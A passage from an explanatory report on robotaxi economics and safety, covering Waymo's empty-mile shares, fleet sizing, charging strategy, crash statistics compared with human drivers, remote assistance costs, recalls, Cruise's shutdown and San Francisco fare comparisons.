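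A change in which cars the filing covers might also have played a part. In July Waymo could not yet charge California riders for trips in the Ojai, according to Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026). Companies report their pilot and commercial services separately, and Waymo probably reported the free rides under the pilot. Once the CPUC approved the Ojai in August, its miles could have moved into the commercial figures. This effect was probably small, because the pilot accounted for only about 1 percent of the records Waymo filed in the second quarter.

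Nobody outside Waymo can tell which explanation is right. The filings put all miles without an assigned ride into one total, so miles driven while waiting for a request in San Francisco are combined with miles spent exploring Sacramento or going to charge. Waymo also keeps the number of trips in each census tract confidential, and the public figures don't include the number of cars in service. The summer slump, the return to freeways and the approval of the expansion all came within a few weeks of each other. Monthly mileage would help separate them. If the empty share fell back to near 41 percent in September, that would suggest the slump was the cause, and if it stayed high, that would suggest the expansion was.

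### Where the empty miles come from

A robotaxi drives empty when it is waiting for a request, heading to a pickup, moving to an area where requests are more likely, or going to or from the depot to charge. The CPUC records the drive to the pickup separately but combines the other three.

| Waymo in California | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.22 million | 4.08 million |
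| Miles with no ride assigned | 7.4 million (26%) | 11.1 million (33%) |
| Miles to the pickup | 4.2 million (15%) | 4.9 million (15%) |
| Miles with a passenger | 16.6 million (59%) | 17.3 million (52%) |
| All miles | 28.1 million | 33.3 million |

For the third quarter, Hubbard gives the total mileage, the share driven empty and a 50 percent rise in miles with no ride assigned. The other mileage figures in that column are calculated from these. Cars had no ride assigned for almost three quarters of the extra miles. For each ride, they drove an average of 2.7 miles with no ride assigned and 1.2 miles to the pickup.

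Waymo's cars could park between rides, but they seem to keep moving for much of that time. In the second quarter, they spent about 17 minutes between rides and drove around ten empty miles per hour of waiting, which is close to normal speed in heavy city traffic. Some of those miles may be trips to the depot, in which case this rate overstates how much the cars drive while waiting for riders.

Charging adds miles because there are few places to do it. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge*, a paper by three operations researchers, reports that Waymo's San Francisco cars have relied mostly on one depot in the south-east of the city. It estimates that a Jaguar driving continuously at 30 to 40 miles an hour would empty its battery in about six hours and might need several depot visits a day. Waymo's cars are much slower than that. A Jaguar has a range of about 250 miles, or 150 miles if it uses only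 the part of the battery between 20 and 80 percent. At 170 miles a day, it needs a little more than one charge. If the round trip to the depot is ten miles, charging trips would make up about 7 percent of its mileage.

### Human drivers have empty miles too

So far, robotaxis have not done far better than human drivers at avoiding empty miles, although many people in the industry expected them to because one computer can direct the whole fleet. Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, the most thorough study of the California filings, covers 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips between August 2023 and December 2025. The cars were empty for about 46 percent of those miles. The share fell from 64 percent in the first month as the service grew, but levelled off at 43 to 45 percent from the middle of 2025. Abdelhalim cites an earlier study that put the empty share for Uber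 and Lyft drivers at just over 40 percent.

In its headline about the study, Streetsblog (2026) claimed that robotaxis spend as much time without passengers as normal taxis. But the study measured miles, not time, and Waymo's figure was a few points worse than the one for ride-hailing. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because a human driver's trip from home may or may not count and only robotaxis make depot runs. David Zipper, a transport writer, told Streetsblog that industry insiders had assured him empty driving would fall to very low levels.

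Even a small gap in the share of empty miles matters for the cost comparison. A human-driven vehicle-mile costs about $2.16 at 15 miles an hour, or $3.60 per occupied mile if 40 percent of the miles are empty. A Jaguar with the same empty share would cost $2.72 per occupied mile, a saving of 88 cents. If the Jaguar's empty share rises to 48 percent, the saving falls to 47 cents, and at 55 percent it disappears. If the guess about the Ojai's price is right, it could drive two thirds of its miles empty and still cost no more per occupied mile than the human-driven car. But these savings depend on cheap insurance. If the Jaguar's insurance cost as much per ride as Uber's, an occupied mile would cost $4.25 at a 48 percent empty share.

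A robotaxi operator pays for its cars' empty miles, whereas Uber leaves that cost to its drivers, so the operator has more reason to cut them. It also has more control over where the cars go.

### Idle at night, short at rush hour

A company that owns its cars has the same number at 4 a.m. on Tuesday as at 6 p.m. on Friday, so it has to choose how much of peak demand to serve. A hypothetical city needs 100 cars during six busy hours, 60 during ten ordinary hours and 15 during eight night hours. The table compares fleets of different sizes in this city.

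| Cars owned | Requests served | Car-hours used |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 55% |
| 80 | 91% | 63% |
| 60 | 82% | 75% |

The operator can serve everyone and leave nearly half of its car-hours unused, or keep the cars busy and turn away one rider in five. Real fleets can use some of the idle time at night for charging and cleaning. But a car needed only on Friday and Saturday evenings is idle for far longer than that work takes, and in the worked example a parked Jaguar still costs about $83 a day in interest, depot space, insurance and data.

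Waymo seems to lean towards having enough cars to meet demand. Its California service fulfilled 95.0 to 95.9 percent of requests in each quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. These are quarterly averages, so there could have been shortages on Friday evenings, for example. The figures also leave out people who saw a long wait and never requested a ride.

Each Waymo car in California drives about 89 miles a day with passengers. At 11 to 15 miles an hour, that takes six to eight hours, so the cars earn money for roughly 37 to 51 percent of a 16-hour working day. The 52 percent that Nunes and his co-authors assumed was, if anything, a bit generous for these cars.

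### Stay, reposition or recharge

When a robotaxi drops off a passenger, the operator has to decide what the car does next. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* uses a mathematical model to find the best decision, accounting for both the car's location and its battery.

The model divides a city into zones, with a depot outside them, and divides the battery into levels. At any time, a car is carrying a passenger, driving empty to another zone, waiting in a zone, charging, or parked at the depot. Carrying a passenger, driving empty and waiting each use one level of battery. Charging takes a fixed set-up time plus a little more for each level restored.

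The model doesn't track individual cars. It calculates how many cars an hour should move between each combination of zone and battery level, and picks the flows that bring in the most fare revenue after subtracting the cost of empty driving. It has three main constraints:

- Cars can't serve more riders in a zone than ask for a ride.
- As many cars must leave each combination of zone and battery level as arrive there.
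- The total time that all the cars spend on everything, including charging, can't exceed what the fleet has.

Under the best plan, each zone has a battery threshold, and only cars below it may return to the depot to charge. Those cars should never drive empty to another zone to look for work. The threshold is higher where the depot is near or riders are scarce, because the operator gives up little by charging early there. A car that waits until its battery is nearly flat may end up far from the depot and have to make a long empty trip.

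Above the threshold, the best place to send an empty car depends on its charge. Low-battery cars should go to zones near the depot, and fully charged ones to busy zones far from it. The paper calls a zone "battery-sensitive" if one more level of charge is worth a lot there.

A small example in the paper has 20 cars and two zones, and every rider travels from zone 2 to zone 1. Under the best plan, a car's cycle lasts 13.5 time units: 3 charging, 4 carrying passengers, 3 driving back empty to zone 2, and 3.5 going to and from the depot. Because all the demand runs one way, the cars carry passengers only 29.6 percent of the time, and they serve 59 percent of riders. If the operator ignores the battery, it recalls a car only when its battery is flat, and 82 percent of cycles end with a wasteful detour through zone 2. The cars then carry passengers 26 percent of the time and serve 52 percent of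 riders.

The paper then applied the model to Manhattan, using New York's records of Uber and Lyft trips in 2025. It assumed 7,000 robotaxis, 64 zones, a depot in Queens and an hour for each depot visit. Between 3 and 9 p.m. on a Monday, the whole fleet was out but served only 69.6 percent of requests. Between midnight and 6 a.m., 4.7 percent of the fleet was parked at the depot, not counting cars waiting in the streets.

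The best plan raised profit by at least 10.5 percent in the busy period, or about $13,000 an hour, compared with ignoring the battery. At night the gain was at least 30.1 percent, or about $6,100 an hour. The estimated annual gain is roughly $64 million, or about $25 a day for each car. For a car that drives 170 miles a day, that would be 15 cents a mile.

The real gain is probably smaller. The annual figure treats every hour outside a 30-hour weekly peak as if it were the middle of Monday night. The baseline is also an operator that ignores the battery until it is nearly flat, and Waymo seems unlikely to run its cars that way. A simple rule that keeps low-battery cars out of battery-sensitive zones captured 79 percent of the gain, and adding another for early returns raised this to 83 percent. With six depots instead of one, the gain from the best plan shrank but stayed above 2.5 percent.

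The best plan included early charging only if the depot could charge at least about 13 percent of the fleet at once. About 1,000 charging places were enough for the fleet of 7,000 cars.

### Why bigger fleets have shorter pickups

If free cars are scattered at random over a city, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is

distance = 1 ÷ (2 × √d)

where d is the number of free cars per square mile. Four times as many free cars halve the distance. Waymo has about 1,200 cars for 330 square miles around San Francisco. If a third of them were free at a given moment, the nearest would be 0.45 miles away on average. With about 100 cars for 60 square miles in Nashville, it would be 0.67 miles. Actual pickups in California average 1.2 miles, partly because streets aren't straight lines and riders and cars cluster in different places.

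A large company therefore has an advantage that a small one can't easily copy. Shorter pickups mean fewer empty miles, and riders who wait less are more likely to order again. But each added car helps less as the fleet grows. Going from 100 cars to 400 shortens the average pickup much more than going from 1,000 to 1,300. Driving to pickups also accounts for less than half of empty miles. If Waymo halved its pickup distance in California and changed nothing else, the share of its miles driven empty would fall from 47.9 to about 44 percent.

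The filings partly support the density effect. Between December 2023 and December 2024, Waymo's monthly rides in California grew from 73,000 to 541,000, and the average drive to a pickup fell from 1.12 miles to 0.79. Abdelhalim found that pickup driving made up a shrinking share of all miles up to the end of 2025, and he thinks the likely reason is that a larger fleet with more riders spread its cars more evenly. Since early 2025, however, the average drive to a pickup has got longer, from 0.75 miles in February 2025 to 1.03 in June 2026. During that period Waymo was expanding into suburbs, where cars are further apart. Rides also got longer, so the share of pickup miles did not rise as fast.

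Free cars also compete with each other for riders. *A Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Model for Ride-Hailing* (Gao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a free car's chance of getting a request on a street as 1 − e^(−γλ/f), where e is about 2.718, λ is the number of requests, f is the number of free cars passing through, and γ measures how easily cars and riders find each other. If γ is 1 and there is one free car per request, each car has a 63 percent chance of a ride. With twice as many free cars and the same number of requests, each has a 39 percent chance, and the total number of rides rises by only 25 percent. So an operator that doubles its fleet on the same streets gets shorter pickups, but its cars also spend more time driving without a rider unless demand grows as well.

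## How reliable the driving must be, and what failures cost

The cost figures so far are for a robotaxi that drives itself wherever the operator sends it. To do that, it has to avoid crashes, keep moving without help from people, and work in the places and weather in which people want rides. A car can be good at one of these and poor at another. For example, a car that stops whenever it is unsure will rarely hit anyone but will often block the road. One that stays on quiet streets in dry weather may never crash or get stuck, but it will have few customers.

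Crashes cost money through claims and repairs, and a company can lose its permit after a bad one. The operator must pay staff to free a stuck car, which earns nothing in the meantime. The operator also loses the rides it would have sold on streets and in weather that the software can't handle, though these losses never appear as a cost in its accounts.

Crash statistics miss many robotaxi failures. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a proposal from San Francisco's county transport authority, lists robotaxis that obstructed emergency crews, drove into oncoming traffic and blocked buses. The authority wants regulators to count unplanned stops and cars that had to be retrieved, as well as collisions.

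### Why each improvement is harder than the last

Common situations are the easiest to fix because a fleet meets them every day, which gives engineers plenty of recordings to work from. As the software improves, the remaining mistakes come from a great many situations that are each very rare. In 2026 Waymo's cars had trouble with a police officer who briefly disappeared from view while directing traffic, with closed freeway lanes and with flooded roads, and fixing one of these problems does almost nothing for the others.

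A rule that works in one situation can be wrong in another. Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, according to the recall report quoted by The Washington Times (2026). A similar conflict may have occurred around school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal car safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then set off again before the lights went out. It also mentions features meant to stop the cars from holding up priority vehicles.

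Rare faults are hard to find. If a fault appears once every 10 million miles, Waymo's California cars would encounter it about three times a quarter, but a newcomer with 100 cars, each driving 170 miles a day, would encounter it about once every 19 months. A small operator can therefore have a clean record and still have many undiscovered faults.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

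Deaths are so rare per mile that proving anything about them takes enormous distances. In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, start with F, the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To be 95 percent confident that F is below some benchmark, a fleet needs so many clean miles that a fleet exactly at the benchmark would have only a 5 percent chance of managing them:

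(1 − F)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F)

To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is below F per mile, the fleet must drive ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) miles without a death. This is close to 3 ÷ F, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

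The same formula gives much shorter distances for less serious events. The 2022 death rate in the table comes from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Deaths, 2022 | 1.34 | 224 million |
| Reported injuries, 2013 | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes, 2013 | 190 | 1.6 million |

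These are minimums because they assume no failures. One death raises the 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, a fleet would have to drive until 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. By the same methods, a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to show it.

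Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling rides. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, had 55 test cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo has since reached the mileage needed for such proof by carrying passengers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company, and at more than 4 million miles a week they would have passed 275 million within days.

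That doesn't settle the question of deaths. The 275 million miles count as proof only if nobody died, and RAND's benchmark is a national average that includes freeways, which Waymo mostly avoided. Waymo considers its mileage still too low for a meaningful comparison of deaths and doesn't report them separately. The calculation also assumes that the driving system never changes, but Waymo's total combines miles driven over several years with different software and hardware. The Ojai opened to all riders only in August, so it has contributed few of those miles.

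The 3 ÷ F rule applies to repairs as well. If a fault appears once in 10 million miles, Waymo needs about 30 million miles without it to be 95 percent confident that a fix has made any difference. That is nearly a full quarter of driving in California. Waymo recalled its software over school bus violations in December 2025 and updated it, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

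Simulation can find some faults faster. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that tests driving software in realistic virtual traffic. In about 6,000 runs, the planning module of Autoware, an open-source driving system, crashed the simulated car once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact position of everything around the car, so this rate excludes crashes caused by errors in detecting objects. Simulation can reveal failures in unusual situations only if the simulator contains or can generate those situations.

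### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Waymo has driven far enough for a good comparison with human drivers on crashes that are more common than fatal ones. The company compares its record with police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways from the human figures, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report. Both sets of figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

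*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent comparison released in July 2026, covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial bumps, and human drivers don't, so the researchers read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent, which left 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars.

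| Crash type | Waymo cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Police-reportable crash (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
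| Injury crash (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The intervals in the first three rows are estimates from Waymo's crash counts. The serious-injury figure is based on three crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even if Waymo's true average for that distance were almost nine, its cars would still have far fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

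The advantage has also persisted as the service has grown. An early analysis, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The figure over 271 million miles is 82 percent.

The choice of human benchmark matters more than the statistical error, most clearly in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had, while Teoh and colleagues found 76 percent fewer injury crashes and 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. Waymo assumes that human drivers would have had 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on its San Francisco streets, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, the average for the whole urban area. Waymo's number is higher because its cars spend much of their time in dense, crash-prone districts and because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes. Without that correction,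 Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to about 74 percent.

In Austin, Waymo's cars had a crash rate 3 percent higher than human drivers', but that was based on two crashes. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers. Over Waymo's longer record, its cars had nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

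About half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and usually another car runs into the Waymo, which better software can only partly prevent. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind only 40 percent less often, a difference that may be due to chance.

### Objections to the comparison

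Critics in Streetsblog USA (2026) argue that the average human driver is too low a standard. That average includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". Waymo has also compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated and compared with Waymo's.

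Uber and Lyft drivers would be a more useful benchmark here, because passengers and the platforms' insurers want to know whether a robotaxi is safer than the ride it would replace. According to Waymo, no public data on ride-hailing crashes and mileage would allow a comparison across the same range of crashes. Professional drivers may drive more safely than the public, or less safely because they work long hours and late nights, so the 82 percent figure doesn't automatically apply to them.

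Analysts also object that Waymo chooses where it drives, keeping its cars to city streets it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Excluding freeways from the human figures partly answers this, but it also means that the safety record covers hardly any freeway driving, which is where Waymo had its worst problems in 2026. The record doesn't cover driving in snow either, because the cities in the data get very little, though Waymo already has dozens of cars in Denver.

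Many Waymo cars are empty, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. Nobody was in the car in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Of those, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when someone was aboard. This makes Waymo's injury figures look slightly better, but it can't explain most of the gap with human drivers. Airbags open whether or not there is a passenger, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

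The most serious limitation may be that nearly all the evidence comes from one company, Waymo, and researchers can infer very little from its record about the safety of rivals' cars. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies publish little or none, and no national rule requires them to, so researchers can count Tesla's or Zoox's crashes but can't easily calculate a crash rate. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls the patchwork of data a major blind spot.

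Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect robotaxis to be flawless while quietly accepting tens of thousands of deaths a year with human drivers. He is right about the double standard, but operators have to plan for the standard that regulators and riders apply.

### What insurance claims show

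Insurance claims provide a separate check on safety, because an insurer pays only when someone can show that the car was at fault. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers from the same areas, and no injury claims. The second study covered 25.3 million miles in four cities, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That study found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Compared only with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

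Comparing Waymo's cars with recent models addresses a reasonable complaint about the crash data, which compare its modern Jaguars with other people's older cars. The research is weaker because Waymo took part in it and because 25 million miles is less than a tenth of what Waymo's cars have now driven.

If a robotaxi's insurance premium fell in proportion to its claims, it would be much lower than the premium for ride-hailing. Uber's insurance charge works out to about 73 cents a mile for the example car. Taking off 88 to 92 percent leaves 6 to 9 cents, less than the 15 cents in the worked example. An insurer probably wouldn't go that low, because it has to allow for lawsuits against a very wealthy company and can't assume that a good record in Phoenix will carry over to a new city or type of road.

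### What getting stuck costs

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to an article from The AV Market Strategist reproduced by Human Progress.

At Nunes and Hernandez's cost of about $24 an hour for each desk, 70 desks would cost about $284,000 a week. Waymo put its driving in early 2026 at over 4 million miles a week, so

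remote assistance = $284,000 ÷ 4 million miles = about 7 cents per vehicle-mile

That is close to the 9 cents in the worked example, and a little lower because these cars drove about 190 miles a day instead of 170. The hourly cost is the weakest part of the estimate. At $50 an hour, including supervisors, offices and software, the cost per mile would be 15 cents. Using staff in lower-wage countries would reduce it.

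Increasing the number of cars per agent lowers the cost per mile sharply at first, then very little. The table assumes that an agent costs $24 an hour and a car drives 170 miles a day. According to the same article, Chinese regulators used to require one agent for every three cars, and Pony.ai had reached one for every 20 by early 2025.

| Cars per remote agent | Cost per vehicle-mile |
|---|---|
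| 3 | $1.14 |
| 20 | $0.17 |
| 43 | $0.08 |
| 100 | $0.03 |

With three cars per agent, remote staff cost almost as much per mile as a human driver does on fast suburban roads, and the operator also has to buy the cars. At 43 cars per agent, the operator already gets most of the possible saving on remote staff. Doubling the ratio from there would save about 4 cents more per mile, less than cutting the Jaguar's price by 10 percent would.

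In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or once every 206 miles, according to Hubbard. A typical car needs help a little less than once a day, and about one ride in 25 involves a stop, though not always while the passenger is aboard. The rate was the same in the second quarter, so stops increased along with the extra empty miles.

If cars elsewhere stopped as often as those in California, 4 million miles a week would mean about 19,600 stops. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes about 11,760 hours of work a week, or 36 minutes per stop, which costs more than $14 at $24 an hour. Few stops can take nearly that long, but agents also answer questions from cars that haven't stopped, and they probably spend a good part of their time waiting for calls.

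Idle time for remote agents is hard to avoid, because calls bunch together when a storm or a big event leaves many cars needing help at once, and a car stuck across a junction can't be left in a queue. California's rules from April 2026 also require companies to answer police and firefighters within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. So Waymo has to staff for its worst hour, and halving the number of stops would not halve the staffing cost. A large fleet can spread this cost better, because agents who aren't busy with one city can help with a surge in another.

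### What crashes cost per mile

The expected cost of crashes per mile is the number of crashes per mile multiplied by the average cost per crash. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, down from 291 collisions in the second. California counts any contact, however slight. Nationally, about 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mile an hour.

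At 6.0 collisions per million miles, every $10,000 of average cost per collision adds 6 cents a mile. The 15 cents for insurance in the worked example would cover an average of $25,000 per collision, which seems ample when so many cause only scratches. Uber's rate of 73 cents a mile would cover about $122,000 per collision, which is hard to believe. The collision data suggest that the lower insurance figure is much closer to the truth, and that the example Jaguar's cost is nearer $1.63 a mile than $2.21.

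A rare, very large claim can push costs far above the average. Waymo's 4,488 driverless cars would drive about 278 million miles a year if they matched the miles per car in California. A single $50 million settlement would add 18 cents to the cost of each mile, more than doubling the insurance cost per mile for that year. This risk is a good reason for an operator to buy insurance, and for an insurer to charge well above the average claim.

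Society loses more from crashes than insurers pay out. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that American crashes have an economic and social cost of more than $800 billion a year, or at least 27 cents for each of the nearly 3 trillion miles driven. If robotaxis cut this by 68 to 82 percent, the cost would fall to between 5 and 9 cents, a saving of about 20 cents a mile. Most of that saving would go to people who would have been hurt, their families and their health insurers, and the operator would get only the part that shows up in lower claims.

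### When every car has the same fault

If an Uber driver makes a serious mistake, Uber loses one driver, but every car in a robotaxi fleet runs the same software, so a mistake by one is evidence about all of them. Suppose each of 4,000 cars had an independent 1 percent chance of being out of action on any day. About 40 cars would be out on a typical day, and almost never more than 60. If instead the whole fleet had a 1 percent chance of being stopped by a single fault each day, the average number of cars out would be the same, but the operator would have no cars running three or four days a year.

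Waymo suspended freeway driving twice in 2026 after its cars entered closed sections of road. On April 11, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on April 19 this happened five more times. Waymo stopped freeway driving in Phoenix while engineers worked on the problem. On May 18, seven cars drove between the cones of a lane closure in the San Francisco Bay Area, and three days later Waymo stopped driving on all U.S. freeways, including those in Los Angeles and Miami (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*). In June it recalled 3,871 cars.

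The failure rate behind this was low. SFist (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars safely pass construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. That would be about 380,000 times from April 11 to May 18, so the 13 known failures would be about one in 29,000. Most of those zones were probably on ordinary streets, so the freeway failure rate was probably higher. Even so, most businesses would be happy with such reliability, but it was not good enough for cars driving at speed past road workers.

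Waymo's cars began returning to freeways at the end of July. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from the state's freeways after three entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident. Waymo also stopped freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, because its cars there might have the same fault.

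On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, one over how its cars respond to closed freeway lanes and one over officers' hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they covered 4,488 cars, the entire driverless fleet. The cars had received the fix for hand signals on November 6, but Waymo was still working on the freeway fix. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the June recall as Waymo's sixth, so the November filings bring the total to at least eight.

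A recall is less disruptive for a robotaxi company than for a carmaker. When a carmaker recalls a faulty part, owners have to bring their cars in one by one, and some never do. Waymo owns its cars and can send them all new software. Although a flaw in that shared software can affect every car, a lesson from one car in Phoenix can also reach the whole fleet.

The bigger cost comes from withdrawing service while the operator works on a fix. Weekly rides in California in July and August were 13 percent below April's peak, though summer may account for part of the drop. Hubbard's analysis links the slump to the freeway pause, because many people will take an Uber if a robotaxi trip takes twice as long on city streets.

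Bad weather can also take robotaxis off the road. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The temporary remedy was to update the maps and restrict driving in bad weather. That same month Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Dallas and Houston because of storms and flooding. These restrictions make the cars safer, but they reduce service when people least want to walk.

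A short halt of the whole fleet would be cheap, and an operator can survive several lost weeks. A parked Jaguar still costs about $83 a day, so 4,488 of them would cost about $370,000 a day while earning nothing. Spread over a year's driving, one lost week adds about 1 cent a mile, and the operator also loses the profit on the missing rides.

### What happened to Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, did not survive the halt to its service. In 2023 both companies won permission to sell driverless rides throughout the city. On October 2 of that year, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then dragged her. She stayed pinned underneath it until emergency crews arrived.

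A human driver hit the pedestrian first, and many drivers in the Cruise car's position might also have hit her. The dragging was the software's failure, because the car moved off with her beneath it. In October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars everywhere. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

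Cruise's wider safety record is harder to judge because Teoh and colleagues did not have its mileage and so could not calculate a crash rate. They found 41 crashes involving its driverless cars that would probably have been reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023, when Waymo had 16. They thought the company's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22 percent of Cruise's crashes and 16 percent of Waymo's. Cruise may have had worse software than Waymo or may have driven more in the difficult parts of San Francisco.

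GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 and turned to automated driving for privately owned cars, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025). Cruise had lost its permits because of a single crash and its response to it. GM had already spent more than $10 billion on the company, and it decided that rebuilding the business would take too much time and money in a market where Waymo was ahead. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Teoh and colleagues name that crash and Cruise's as the two that were enough to shut down driverless programmes.

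A Jaguar is worth about $87,500 on average over its life. If an operator has a 5 percent chance each year of losing its permits, and with them the use of the car, its expected loss is $4,375 per car a year, or 7 cents a mile, as much as the whole remote assistance team costs. This rough estimate leaves out the software, where most of GM's money had gone.

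## What riders pay, and whether they ride more

Waymo has so far charged San Franciscans more than Uber and Lyft do, although robotaxis are supposed to win riders by being cheap. Plenty of people have ridden anyway, and it isn't obvious why they pay extra or how many more rides they would take if the fare came down.

### Fares in San Francisco

The best price data come from Obi, an app that compares fares and pickup times across ride services. Obi asked each service for a quote on the same route at the same time, without taking the ride. The first round collected nearly 90,000 offers from Waymo, UberX and Lyft's standard service between March 25 and April 25, 2025 (CleanTechnica, 2025). The next round, from November 27, 2025 to January 1, 2026, added Tesla and covered nearly 95,000 simulated rides in San Francisco and the South Bay, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose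 on wait times* (2026).

Comparing prices for the same routes and times matters because people may use Waymo and Uber for different kinds of trips. The companies' average fares would then reflect differences in the trips as well as in the prices.

| Average fare | Spring 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | Spring 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | $23.20 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | $18.30 |
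| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | $17.30 |
| Tesla, with an employee aboard | | $8.17 | $11.50 |
| Waymo's premium over Uber | 31% | 13% | 27% |
| Waymo's premium over Lyft | 41% | 27% | 34% |

Waymo's premium over Uber shrank by $2.63 between the first two rounds, mostly because Uber's price rose by $1.89. Obi's chief executive, Ashwini Anburajan, said at the time that price was becoming more important as Waymo's novelty faded, according to Digital Today.

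The gap seems to have widened again a few months later. In April 2026 Obi (2026) reported that average fares had risen since December by 41 percent at Tesla, 18 percent at Waymo, 12 percent at Lyft and 5 percent at Uber. It gave no dollar averages, so the last column of the table applies those increases to the winter figures. The results fit Obi's remark that a Tesla ride cost roughly half as much as a Waymo ride. But the April figures come from searches by app users between March 1 and April 14, while the winter figures came from simulated requests. If the users wanted longer rides than the simulated ones, the average would rise even if no company changed its prices. The comparison with winter is therefore much weaker than the one between the first two rounds.

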